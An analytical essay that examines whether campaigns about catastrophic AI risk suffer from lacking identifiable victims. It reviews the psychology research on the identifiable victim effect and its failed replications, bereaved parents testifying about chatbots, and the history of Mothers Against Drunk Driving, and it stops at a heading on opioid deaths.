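# Identifiable victims, bipartisan causes and catastrophic AI risk

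## Identified victims, statistical victims and the argument about AI risk

In an essay for *Problems in Public Expenditure Analysis* (1968), the American economist Thomas Schelling compared two appeals for money. In the first, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers fill the post office with small change for her. In the second, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, and preventable deaths will rise slightly. Schelling wrote that in the second case "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

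Writers on charity, health spending and risk have used the contrast ever since, and it is now part of an argument about artificial intelligence. Bereaved parents and injured survivors spoke for American campaigns against drunk driving, opioid deaths and online harm to children, and politicians of both parties found such people hard to attack. Campaigners who fear that advanced AI could kill enormous numbers of people have no such spokespeople. How much this matters depends on several claims about psychology and politics, and a person could accept some and reject others.

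Banzhaf (2013) recounts in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* that Schelling wanted to put a money value on public safety measures without pricing anybody's life, so he valued reductions in risk instead. In Banzhaf's example, cleaner air in a city of one million people cuts each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000, which saves two lives on average. Residents can't know whether they are among the two, but an economist can ask what the very small reduction in risk is worth to each of them. Government agencies around the world now routinely use this kind of figure when they assess road safety or air pollution.

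Banzhaf traces the problem back before the essay, to a study finished in 1950 by RAND, a think tank then working for the US Air Force. RAND's analysts were looking for the best mix of bombs and bombers for a strike on the Soviet Union. They gave no weight to the lives of aircrew, and recommended swarms of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's commanders were furious. Neither side could have named anyone who would die, but the commanders, many of them former pilots, could presumably picture the crews in a way the analysts could not.

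An identified victim is a particular person known to have been harmed or to be in danger. A statistical victim is one of a number of people expected to come to harm, none of whom can be picked out yet. Identified victims are usually presented with names and photographs, but the definition does not require them. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) treat a victim as identified once chance or somebody's decision has settled who she is, even if the person asked to help never learns anything about her. The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to help an identified victim more than statistical victims in equal need.

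The standard example of an identified victim is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987. Her family received over $700,000 in donations. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, remark that similar sums spent on preventive care could have saved hundreds of children, but that money for such care is difficult to raise. They also found this asymmetry in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, where opponents could point to particular workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could point only to jobs that would presumably appear somewhere.

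Jenni and Loewenstein wanted to know what produces the effect, and they separated four differences that stories like Jessica's run together:

- **Vividness.** The public has seen the identified victim's picture and watched her parents cry on television.
- **Certainty.** She will die unless somebody acts, whereas a statistical death is only probable.
- **Concentration.** Jessica was one out of one. If 120 people are going to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly, until the plane comes down and they become 120 out of the 120 on board.
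- **Timing.** People decide about an identified victim after the accident, when they can ask who is to blame. They decide about statistical victims beforehand, when nobody has done anything yet.

On the concentration account, statistical and identified victims are the ends of a continuum that runs from a low risk spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake to favour identified victims. Douglas MacLean, whom Jenni and Loewenstein cite, thinks that lavish rescues make no sense even as a way of reducing risk, while Allan Gibbard thinks it is immoral to stand by when one could save an identifiable person. Campaigners can leave that dispute open, because they need to know how people actually respond.

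### Why catastrophic AI risk is hard to picture

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction. It lacks nearly all the features that Jenni and Loewenstein link to greater concern for victims. It has no identifiable victim, the harm is uncertain and, so far, there is no culprit. Concentration could raise or lower concern. Extinction would kill every member of the group, the pattern that alarms people most, but before the event the risk is of unknown size and spread over everybody alive, which makes it easy to ignore.

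Part of the difficulty is that the harm lies in the future. The extra deaths in Schelling's hospitals did too, but everyone has some idea of what it is to die in a bad hospital. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, that nothing in human experience resembles a takeover by superintelligent machines. Films such as *The Terminator* supply images, but they also make the danger look like fiction. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) quotes the journalist Bryan Walsh, who makes a similar point, that people judge risks by emotional memory and have no memories of this kind of risk. This is closely related to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, which Yudkowsky (2008) had already applied to global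 disasters.

People also dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues write that leading AI researchers support the case for existential risk, but also that both experts and the general public consider a catastrophe unlikely. Both can be true, because someone who puts the chance at five per cent may call it unlikely and still worry seriously about it. But campaigners have no figure comparable to Banzhaf's one in 500,000, which opponents of a clean-air rule might resent but could hardly dismiss as speculation.

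"Catastrophe" also covers outcomes that differ greatly in who would survive to talk about them, a distinction that is essential to a question about victims. Some policy proposals already make it. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), for example, names catastrophic and existential risks separately in a suggested amendment to Circular A-4, the guidance US agencies use to weigh costs and benefits.

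Statistical victims can become identified ones. On the first of January, forecasters can estimate how many people drunk drivers will kill that year, but not who they will be. By the end of December, the victims and the cause of their deaths are known, and some of their families are angry enough to campaign. Schelling's hospital patients remain statistical victims because they die one at a time and no relative can show that the missing sales tax was to blame. If terrorists used an AI system to design a nerve agent and killed ten thousand people with it, the victims would soon be identified, and lawmakers would hear from survivors and bereaved families. Their testimony would come too late to prevent that attack, but it might come in time to prevent another.

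Human extinction would leave nobody to testify or listen. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people still comes to eighty million expected deaths by Schelling's arithmetic, but there is no possible future in which those eighty million die and the rest of humanity mourns them, because either everybody dies or nobody does. Loss of human control without mass death is an intermediate case, since people would survive but might no longer have institutions able to act on their complaints.

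The nuclear case suggests that a smaller catastrophe can make people fear a larger one. The television film *The Day After* (1983) moved opinion on nuclear war although no full nuclear war had happened. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and to the many millions of people in 1983 who had lived through the Second World War. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and on some accounts it would be reckless to wait for one. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener observes that societies can learn from experience to manage shared resources, but argues that rare catastrophes are neglected partly because examples are not available. AlgorithmWatch, summarising the view of those who fear superintelligence, says that they want the danger prevented in advance because a hostile system would move too fast for anyone to respond.

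### The argument in five steps

A messenger is the person who puts a cause to the public or to lawmakers, as distinct from what that person says. Present-day AI harm is damage that people already attribute to AI, such as chatbot-linked suicides, sexual deepfakes, lost jobs or the local effects of data centres. With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. Identified victims move people more than numbers do.
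2. Victims and their families make messengers whom neither party can easily attack.
3. Such messengers helped to keep drunk driving, the opioid epidemic and child safety online bipartisan, meaning that substantial numbers of both Republicans and Democrats backed action.
4. Catastrophic AI risk has no identified victims.
5. Campaigners against it must therefore find substitutes for victims, or borrow the victims of present-day AI harm.

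Parts of this argument appear throughout the AI debate. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of the research group Social Change Lab, says that "Without human-centered stories, people find it hard to connect." The article adds that AI has not yet had a trigger event comparable to Chernobyl, and that when Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist often called a godfather of AI, said he feared for humanity, news coverage moved to other subjects. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post about a study led by Tabi Ward, says existential AI risks have a "statistical victim" nature. The researchers had to invent the victim in their own story about an AI-designed nerve agent.

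The fullest version of the argument comes from a technology founder new to the field, in the 2026 post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The founder argues that stories that move people to act need somebody to rescue, and with extinction "There's no survivor to root for". The post credits this idea to Trippenbach and colleagues, but they make a slightly different point, that people struggle to engage with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. If the problem is the lack of a victim, campaigners need one, but if it is the lack of a personal connection, a threat to the listener's own job might work just as well, even if nobody has died.

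Experiments testing whether identified victims move people more than statistical ones have had mixed results, but even a large effect would not establish that victims make unassailable messengers. Political opponents may still attack a victim whose story moves sympathetic strangers to be generous. Jenni and Loewenstein mention the American debate over "three strikes" laws, which prescribe very long sentences for a third offence. Supporters told the stories of people whom repeat offenders had attacked, and opponents responded with stories of relatively harmless offenders facing life in prison. Both sides had identified victims, but this did not settle the debate.

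Chatbot cases offer better evidence for the political part of the argument. Matthew Raine (2025), testifying to the Senate about the suicide of his son Adam, recalled that the family had thought ChatGPT was a study tool. A father's account of his own son is much harder to contradict than Hinton's predictions about AI, though one may still dispute what caused the death. Kristin Bride, who lost a son to suicide after classmates bullied him online, has also called for AI rules, and Movieguide's *Why Parents Are Urging the US Government to Regulate AI* reported her appeal under a headline containing the words "Transcends Politics". According to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), families wrote to two Republican and two Democratic senators asking for strict safeguards. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) lists claims that chatbots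 feed delusions or encourage suicide among the "rare tech flashpoints that spark bipartisan alarm". These sources show that bereaved parents are campaigning and that the parties agree, but not that the parents produced the agreement.

The main rival explanation is that the victims in these causes were unassailable because nobody opposed the causes' goals. No politician supports drunk driving, so a politician would gain nothing by attacking a bereaved mother who campaigns against it. Her cause, rather than her grief, may protect her from attack.

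The "must" in the conclusion also looks too strong. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and safety provisions in the EU's AI Act as things advocates achieved through expert advice and quiet lobbying, without any victims to speak for them. Some of these gains were fragile, according to the same article. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay its law. In Britain, according to the founder's post, the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, won public backing from over a hundred parliamentarians of several parties by arguing from catastrophic risk itself. It is easier to defend a weaker conclusion, that perhaps a cause can win policies without victims but has trouble keeping them once a well-funded opponent appears.

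In any case, campaigners are already acting on the stronger one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a movement whose donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions, and which now sees an opening because voters of both parties are angry at AI companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may be how existential risk reaches the political agenda. The writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's earlier article, expects such a broad movement to fall for crude slogans and press for misguided or unworkable proposals. If he is right, campaigners who build support by pointing to the victims of other harms may end up taking on the demands of people who care mainly about those harms.

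## How strongly a named victim moves people in experiments

The first step of the argument is that identified victims move people more than numbers do. Psychologists have tested this mostly by paying people a few dollars and then asking them to donate some of it to charity. Early studies found a large difference, but most later studies, with much larger samples, found little or none. Researchers now disagree about whether the effect exists.

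### Why an identified victim might matter more

The usual explanation is sympathy. People seem to have a quick, emotional way of responding to a request and a slower, calculating one. A particular hungry child provokes the emotional response, while a statistic about child hunger mostly prompts calculation. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, a paper on charitable giving, links this to concreteness, since donors can picture one child clearly and feelings attach more easily to a clear picture than to a vague one.

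Another explanation does not depend on sympathy. Most people can't tell whether 4,500 lives is a lot, but they can see that 90 per cent is more than 10 per cent. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, in *Numbing or sensitization?*, give the example of saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported in 1997 that people prefer the first. Jenni and Loewenstein tested this concentration account against the other three, and it was the only one to find strong support, according to Small and Loewenstein, who doubted that it was the whole story.

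People may also feel less as the number of victims grows, an effect the psychologist Paul Slovic called psychic numbing and others call compassion fade. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, describe research in which people gave less when they saw two children in need than when they saw one, although the drop was smaller if the children appeared to be related. People may struggle to hold more than one face in mind, or they may turn away because they know they can't help everyone. But according to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, concern for environmental causes faded with numbers only among non-environmentalists. If that holds for other causes, a movement's members are poor judges of whether it needs a victim, since the numbers already move them.

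If the effect comes from sympathy, campaigners need a person, but if it comes from the share of the group affected, they could describe a danger to one school or one small town without naming anyone.

### The experiments behind the claim

The effect of identification alone is hard to test because a name or photograph also conveys other information. Donors who give more to a girl in a picture may do so because they like how she looks. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by selecting the victim in advance and telling donors nothing about her.

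In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory study, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and those who drew a "lose" card had to hand the tokens back. Those who kept their money could give some of it to a loser identified only by a number, which they drew either just before or just after deciding how much to give. Everyone stayed anonymous throughout. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, against $2.12 for the others, and 46 per cent of them gave at least half their money, against 19 per cent of the others. Small and Loewenstein assigned students to the two versions in whole groups of ten, so the mood of one or two sessions could have affected the results more than the total of 76 students suggests.

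The researchers then tested the idea at shopping centres and the airport in Pittsburgh. They paid 234 people $5 each to fill in a survey, and gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses with poor families. Everyone read about the same four families on the waiting list. Some people were told that the charity had already chosen the family who would get the house, and others that it would choose later, but none of the letters named the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The share who gave anything was 69.5 per cent when the charity had chosen, compared with 56.9 per cent when it had not.

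The letters differ very little. In both, one family out of four would get the house, so the share of the group being helped cannot explain the result. It isn't clear that sympathy can explain it either. When Small and Loewenstein showed the letters to 42 other students, those who read that the charity had chosen a family felt no more sympathetic than the rest. These students were not giving away real money, which may have dulled their feelings, but the researchers admitted that they had no evidence about the mechanism.

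Some of the most widely cited evidence comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, who used a much more vivid victim. They paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her photograph. Others read that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi, that more than 11 million Ethiopians needed food at once, and further figures of this kind. Before reading the appeal, half the people in each group read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect itself, which used Jessica McClure as its example. Average donations were as follows:

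| | Appeal about Rokia | Appeal with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson cut gifts to Rokia by half and had no measurable effect on gifts to the millions, so people treated the two appeals more consistently only by giving less to the girl. Small and colleagues wrote that insight "seems to breed callousness" in this situation.

Small and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with 159 people. Rokia's story alone raised $2.38 on average, the statistics alone $1.14, and the two together $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have reduced giving. In another experiment, with 165 people, some participants first did short arithmetic problems and others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". Those who did arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who wrote about their feelings, but neither exercise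 changed what people gave to statistical victims. The researchers concluded that thinking can suppress existing sympathy but does not easily create it. If they are right, a campaigner who tells one family's story and then adds the national death toll may move people less than if she had told only the story.

Even here, the sympathy explanation had a gap, because people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. The evidence for sympathy was that feelings correlated more strongly with donations among people who had read about Rokia without the lesson (.55) than among everyone else (.33 to .39). Small and colleagues called this "suggestive", which seems about right.

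### What later researchers found

Hart and colleagues pointed out that Rokia's appeal differed from the statistical appeal in several ways besides having an identified victim. It had a photograph, told a story instead of listing facts, explained how the money would help, and was about a child, while the statistics covered adults too. Any of these differences might have raised donations.

Hart and colleagues therefore wrote an appeal whose wording stayed the same whether it was about one girl, Rokia, or about girls across Kenya. They showed it to 1,085 Americans with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. Neither the number of victims nor the picture made a significant difference to readers' feelings or to the amount they said they would donate. In a separate experiment with 924 people, it again made no significant difference whether the appeal described one poor single mother, five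 of them, millions of them, or millions with one as an example.

Hart and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, that found an average correlation of r = .05 between seeing an identified victim and giving more. Identification therefore accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in what people gave. People who see an identified victim give about a tenth of a standard deviation more than people who don't, so if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the identified victim would be the more generous about 53 times in 100. Donations in Small and colleagues' first experiment had a standard deviation of roughly $2, so a tenth is 20 cents on a budget of $5. That experiment found a gap of $1.66 between donations for Rokia and donations for statistical victims, before any lesson.

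The average covers 41 comparisons that differ a good deal. The average was about twice as high, at .10, when the identified victim was a single person, and slightly negative for identified groups. The effect appeared most reliably for a photographed child living in poverty who could not be held responsible for that poverty. The average also includes the people who were taught Small and colleagues' lesson, which lowers it because the lesson nearly eliminated the effect. It leaves out the Habitat experiment, which supported the effect.

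Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed the same pool of studies. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published and disappointing ones not to be. After adjusting for it, they estimated the average effect at r = .002, and calculated that the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The studies with the most statistical power had already found effects near zero, including one with 12,802 participants and an effect of .004.

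Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists theirs as the only recorded attempt and marks it as failed. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, to three decimal places, with a margin of error reaching up to 0.3 per cent. It had explained about 6 per cent in the original experiment, so the replication rules out an effect near that size. It doesn't quite rule out the meta-analysis's modest average, which is 0.25 per cent on the same scale.

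The other classic finding has fared no better. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that Israeli students offered more towards an expensive drug for one sick child when shown the child's name, age and picture, but that the same details did not raise offers for a group of eight. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* records a failed replication by Majumder and colleagues (2024). They recruited 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 passed their checks, and found that people offered about as much for eight children as for one, and for unnamed children as for named ones. The only difference they found was that people offered less when the children were Russian.

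### How defenders of the effect have replied

The replications differ from the originals in ways that might have affected the results. Kogut and Ritov's students could name any sum, whereas Majumder and colleagues asked people how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. The average answer was around $3, and in one condition more than a third of people offered the full $5. Someone who would have given $20 to a named child and $10 to an unnamed one could only have offered $5 to either. Majumder and colleagues acknowledged this problem and said they had also slightly distorted the children's photographs.

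The money was also less real in Hart and colleagues' study, which asked people to promise part of a $50 prize they would probably never win, while Small and colleagues' participants had five one-dollar bills in their hands. But hypothetical money can't be the whole explanation, because Lesner and Rasmussen, whom Hart and colleagues cite, found no difference when a charity mailed real donors appeals with either an identified victim or statistics.

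A researcher needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Small and colleagues had about thirty in each of four groups. If the real effect is as small as the meta-analysis suggests, an experiment of that size would usually miss it, and could detect it only by greatly overestimating it. Many of the replications are also too small to detect it reliably. Hart and colleagues calculated that their own studies could reliably detect an effect of .11 or more, about twice the average in the meta-analysis.

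The method behind the estimate of .002 is also disputed. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which Maier helped to develop, averages over several statistical models, including some in which the effect is exactly zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a critical blog post from Replication Index, argues that this can pull an estimate towards zero twice, so a result near zero does not by itself show that there is no effect. The post discusses the method in general, not this use of it. It gives good reason to doubt the exact value of .002, but does not justify returning to the earlier figures of $2.83 against $1.17.

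Kogut has defended the effect by looking for the conditions in which it appears. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, put some people in a bad mood and others in a good one before asking for donations. People in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, and people in a good mood did not. Audiences are not usually in a good mood when parents testify about a dead child, so this version of the effect might survive in the setting that campaigners care about. But a researcher who tries enough moods, pictures and amounts of money will eventually find a combination that works. Until somebody else repeats the mood experiments with a large sample, they are only a reason to keep the question open.

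Identifying a victim may affect people's feelings more than their donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a series of experiments in which identified victims repeatedly stirred stronger feelings without making people more willing to donate. In one comparison, some people read a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer, and others read an account of a hospital's work. Those who read the letter were more moved but less willing to give, possibly because they felt that no donation could help that child now. A bereaved parent who asks for a law can answer that it would protect other people's children, but her audience must then think about children who have not yet been harmed and whom nobody can name.

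This evidence is almost the reverse of what the founders of the field reported, which was large differences in donations and hardly any in reported feelings. It suggests that a campaigner who has watched a room fall silent during a mother's testimony may be right that people were moved but wrong to assume they will act.

### From donations to policy

Campaigners for AI laws want legislators' votes more than five-dollar donations, and a story that raises money might not help pass a bill. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished two ways of reporting a social problem. Episodic news covers a single case, such as one family that can't pay its heating bill, while thematic news covers the pattern, such as how many families are poor and why. In his experiments on television news, viewers who saw episodic stories about poverty tended to hold poor people themselves responsible, while viewers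 who saw thematic stories were more inclined to blame society or the government. According to Hart and colleagues, his participants were also more supportive of welfare after seeing stories about many people than after seeing stories about one person.

That is the opposite of what the argument about victims requires. It makes sense because a viewer who sees a story about an unemployed man may feel sorry for him but also wonder whether he has really looked for work, a question that an unemployment rate does not raise. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* similarly argues that identifying a victim can reduce donations when people can blame the victim for what happened.

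People can also blame someone other than the victim. Small and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and punished him more. If a drunk driver kills a child on her way to school, nobody will blame her, and people can direct their anger at the driver. A man who dies of an overdose is more likely to be blamed for his own death, at least until his family can point to a company that sold him the drug. Iyengar's finding about poverty may therefore have little bearing on victims whom hardly anyone would blame.

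Tests on other issues have been mixed, but few favour the single victim. Hart had earlier given people a news story about the danger climate change posed to either one polar bear or many. The story about many bears produced more support for climate policy, and the two stories did equally well at persuading people to save energy at home. Kimberly Gross (2008) tested opinion columns against mandatory minimum prison sentences. The columns about one prisoner aroused more sympathy and pity, which were associated with opposition to the sentences, but the column about the general pattern was more persuasive overall. In the experiments by Hart and colleagues, readers' support for government spending on food and other help for the people in the appeal did not depend on whether they had read about one person or millions.

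The victims' country did matter. Support for government help was much higher when the mothers were American than when they were Kenyan, by far the clearest difference in either of Hart and colleagues' experiments. Majumder and colleagues' participants showed a similar preference and were slightly less generous to Russian children. This evidence suggests that when campaigners choose a spokesperson, whether the audience sees that person as one of their own matters more than whether the campaign features a person at all. Finding such a person can be hard in a country divided by party, because a victim one party identifies with may seem like an outsider to the other.

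These experiments also don't measure how well identified victims attract attention, which may be what they do best. Researchers make sure every participant reads the page in front of them, but people outside the laboratory can ignore an appeal. Strangers sent money to Jessica McClure's family largely because television showed the rescue for days, and no broadcaster would have given that much time to statistics on childhood accidents. Editors also picked her case from thousands because it was gripping. Even if a researcher found no difference between the effects of an average photographed child and a paragraph of statistics, a campaigner might still need a victim to get anyone to look.

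Legislators are in a different position from the participants in these studies, who were strangers to the victim, read one page, decided in private and never heard from anyone about it again. A legislator may meet a victim's mother several times, often in front of cameras, and she may live in his district. The parents who campaign for years are also more persistent and better at campaigning than the average victim's family.

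None of the studies discussed here tested a meeting between a bereaved parent and a lawmaker, so they can't show how much such a meeting achieves. Some identified victims seem to move people more than numbers do, especially a single child whom nobody blames, but the evidence is too weak to say that identified victims generally do. The average effect on strangers' donations seems small and may be zero. On policy questions, describing the wider pattern sometimes persuades people more than describing one case.

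This weakens the argument about AI less than one might expect. A senator who is rude to a grieving mother might regret it just because he believes voters would hold it against him, even if he felt nothing special about her child. He could believe that even if psychologists had never found an effect.

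## How drunk driving and the opioid epidemic came to have victims as messengers

Until about 1980, the American public heard about people killed by drunk drivers mainly as a yearly total. A 1968 federal report estimated that alcohol played a part in 800,000 crashes and 25,000 deaths a year. The medical historian Barron Lerner, in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, writes that people paid attention only once victims went public with their stories. In October 1979, a two-inch article in the *New York Times* reported that a record 50,145 people had died in "road accidents" the year before. *Victims of Drunk Driving Crashes*, a training text from the US Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime, cites the article as a sign of how little the press and the public cared.

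Five years later, Congress was threatening to withhold highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. In *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem*, Ross describes the early 1980s as a time when Americans' interpretation of drunk driving changed but the underlying facts did not. Much of the new interpretation came from bereaved and injured families.

### From accidents to crimes

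In November 1979 Cindi Lamb, from Maryland, was driving to a shop with her five-month-old daughter Laura when a drunk driver hit them head-on at 120 miles an hour. The crash left Laura quadriplegic. The driver had no licence or insurance, and his record showed 37 traffic violations, three of them for drunk driving. The following May, in California, a drunk driver killed thirteen-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked to a church carnival. He had left jail two days earlier, after an arrest for another hit-and-run crash. Late in 1980 Cari's mother, Candy Lightner, joined Lamb to form Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD).

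At the time, most Americans thought that someone killed in a drunk-driving crash had been in the wrong place at the wrong time. The law largely reflected this view. States generally classed drunk driving as a misdemeanour even when it killed somebody, and they excluded its victims from crime victim compensation funds. As late as 1982, when 25,165 people died in drunk-driving crashes, a presidential task force on crime victims left drunk driving out of its final report.

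MADD's members argued that the driver had made two choices, to drink and then to drive, and that the second was as dangerous to the public as waving a loaded gun. They stopped calling crashes "accidents" because the word made the driver seem less responsible. Some of the bereaved also objected to hearing that a relative had "died" rather than been killed. With these changes in wording, the public had a wrongdoer to be angry with.

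The victims whose families campaigned were also not typical of everyone who died. Many people who die in alcohol-related crashes are drunk drivers themselves, and nobody founded an organisation in their name. A campaign built around the average victim would have had a harder time. The sociologist Craig Reinarman, whose 1988 history of MADD is a source for the National Academies' *Generating Action* (2018), observed that the group put forward people who were unquestionably innocent, such as the parents of children who had not been driving.

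Lightner and her first volunteers looked for other victims through classified advertisements and sent out newsletters about dealing with the courts. MADD seems to have found people who could testify mainly by helping families. A chapter's advocate, who needed at least 40 hours of training, would sit with a family in court and help them claim compensation and write a victim impact statement, describing to the judge what the crash had done to them. Reading such a statement aloud in court was also practice for a legislative hearing. According to the Office for Victims of Crime, MADD invited victims to join its prevention work when they felt ready.

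An NBC film about Lightner, broadcast in March 1983, brought in many more people, and more than 200 new chapters in 40 states followed. By 1985 MADD had 377 chapters, with at least one in every state but Montana. The organisation later arranged for victims to take turns as president, so that whoever speaks for MADD has suffered a loss, while a professional chief executive and permanent staff run it.

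Press coverage of drunk driving was growing before the film. Researchers at Catholic University searched five major newspapers and 370 periodicals and counted four stories on drunk driving in 1980, 30 in 1981, 116 in 1982 and 219 in 1983. Reporters told Low (2004) that MADD's version of the story was very attractive to journalists and so more likely to be printed, although journalists adopted only some of MADD's language. The laboratory experiments on donations could not have detected this advantage in getting press coverage.

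### The laws the families asked for

Lightner started with a modest and shrewd request for a state task force to consider the problem. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of Reinarman's history, the issue did not look important to politicians, but they could safely back a task force because nobody was likely to oppose one. From then on MADD presented itself as the "Voice of the Victim".

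Many of the tougher measures that followed already existed but lacked a sponsor. In most states a high blood alcohol reading created only a presumption that a driver was drunk, which a good lawyer could rebut. Under a "per se" law, driving above a fixed limit is an offence in itself, so the prosecutor need not show that the driver was swerving or slurring his words. Nebraska and New York passed such laws in 1972, and twelve states had one by 1979. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, published model wording for the remaining states in 1980, the year of Cari Lightner's death. Citizens' groups also lobbied for mandatory jail terms for first or second offences, and for letting the police suspend licences before trial. Volunteers sat in courtrooms to see whether judges applied the law, and both of the monitoring programmes evaluated for the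 Department of Transportation led courts to treat offenders more severely.

States passed 729 laws on drinking and driving between 1981 and 1986. MADD's first federal success came within two years of its founding, when President Reagan signed a bill that set aside highway money for work against drunk driving, according to The Vindicator's *MADD marks 25 years of saving lives on U.S. highways*. The National Minimum Drinking Age Act followed in 1984. Exploros' *Effective Participation Case Study* explains that the act left the drinking age to the states but withheld five per cent of federal highway funds from any state that kept its drinking age below 21. South Dakota sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987. By 1988 every state had complied.

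The families' demands suited the politics of the time. Lerner describes two influences coming together, one from the civil rights and women's movements and the other from the Reagan-era wars on drugs and crime. Reinarman, who was more critical, argued that MADD succeeded when it did largely because its approach matched the administration's, since it blamed individual drivers, asked for punishment and said little about how alcohol was sold. He thought this also suited the alcohol, advertising and broadcasting industries, which feared something worse.

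Alcohol manufacturers gave Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) $50,000 in its early years but had stopped contributing by the mid-1980s. In 1984 MADD decided not to oppose alcohol advertising, which put it on good terms with broadcasters. The National Association of Broadcasters' campaign material for 1985–86 praised citizens' groups as "the driving force" behind recent legislation. A rival group, Remove Intoxicated Drivers, asked for limits on alcohol advertising, and television news treated it differently from MADD.

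MADD added underage drinking to its mission in the late 1990s and later took up alcohol taxes and advertising. Its presidents, like their predecessors, had lost children, but the National Academies report that the broader programme never matched the success of the earlier one. In December 2017 Congress cut federal alcohol taxes by about 16 per cent. Bereaved families' grief helped them much less against an industry with allies in Congress than it had when they wanted drunk drivers punished.

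### How much of the progress belongs to the victims

The best evidence that victims mattered as messengers comes from a 1995 study by the sociologist Mark Wolfson, summarised by the National Academies. It compared MADD's activity across the states to explain the passage of a minimum purchase age of 21. A chapter's legitimacy and lobbying mattered more than its size, revenue and level of organisation. Legitimacy meant that the chapter's president and many of its members had themselves suffered from drunk driving. The result is unusual because it separates the effect of the messengers from the effect of their resources. But every state had the law by 1988, whatever its chapters were like, so legitimacy cannot explain the final outcome, which had a good deal to do with the threat of losing highway funds.

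It is harder to show that the groups saved lives locally. In an earlier study, *Citizens' Movement Against Drunken Driving and the Prevention of Risky Driving*, Wolfson (1989) used data from every US county for which he had it to test whether those with an active group had fewer fatal crashes in 1985. He found no evidence that they did, either overall or on weekend nights, when drunk driving is most common. He called the analysis preliminary, and it may well have missed an effect. People probably start chapters where crashes are frequent, which would hide any benefit, and a state law won by one chapter also protects people in counties without one.

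Nationally, deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell from about 28,000 in 1980 to 16,884 in 1994. The Office for Victims of Crime attributes part of the fall to a lower speed limit, seat belts and airbags. These cannot be the whole explanation, because they also protect people in sober crashes, yet the alcohol-related share of road deaths fell from 57 per cent in 1982 to 40 per cent in 1994. On the same figures, deaths in crashes without alcohol rose from roughly 19,000 to 25,000. Something specific to drinking and driving had changed, though the figures don't show how much of the change came from new laws, better policing, a higher drinking age or a new sense of shame.

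The families had help with all of these. Researchers had identified the problem in the 1960s, and police and courts had to enforce the new laws. NHTSA was also MADD's largest early funder, so the federal government had paid for some of the pressure on itself. At the height of MADD's activity, the government also ran its own campaign, "Friends don't let friends drive drunk", which nobody has rigorously evaluated. Itzhak Yanovitzky, whose work the National Academies cite, traced a sequence in which news coverage, largely prompted by MADD, influenced legislation, which then changed how people behaved. If he is right, the families' main contribution was to get officials to act sooner on measures that experts had already drafted.

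Experts on catastrophic AI risk who hope for an ally like Lightner should notice how much was already in place when she arrived. Nobody disputed the death toll, anyone who had been to a bar was familiar with what caused the deaths, and state legislators had a model law they could copy.

### Opioid deaths in districts of both parties

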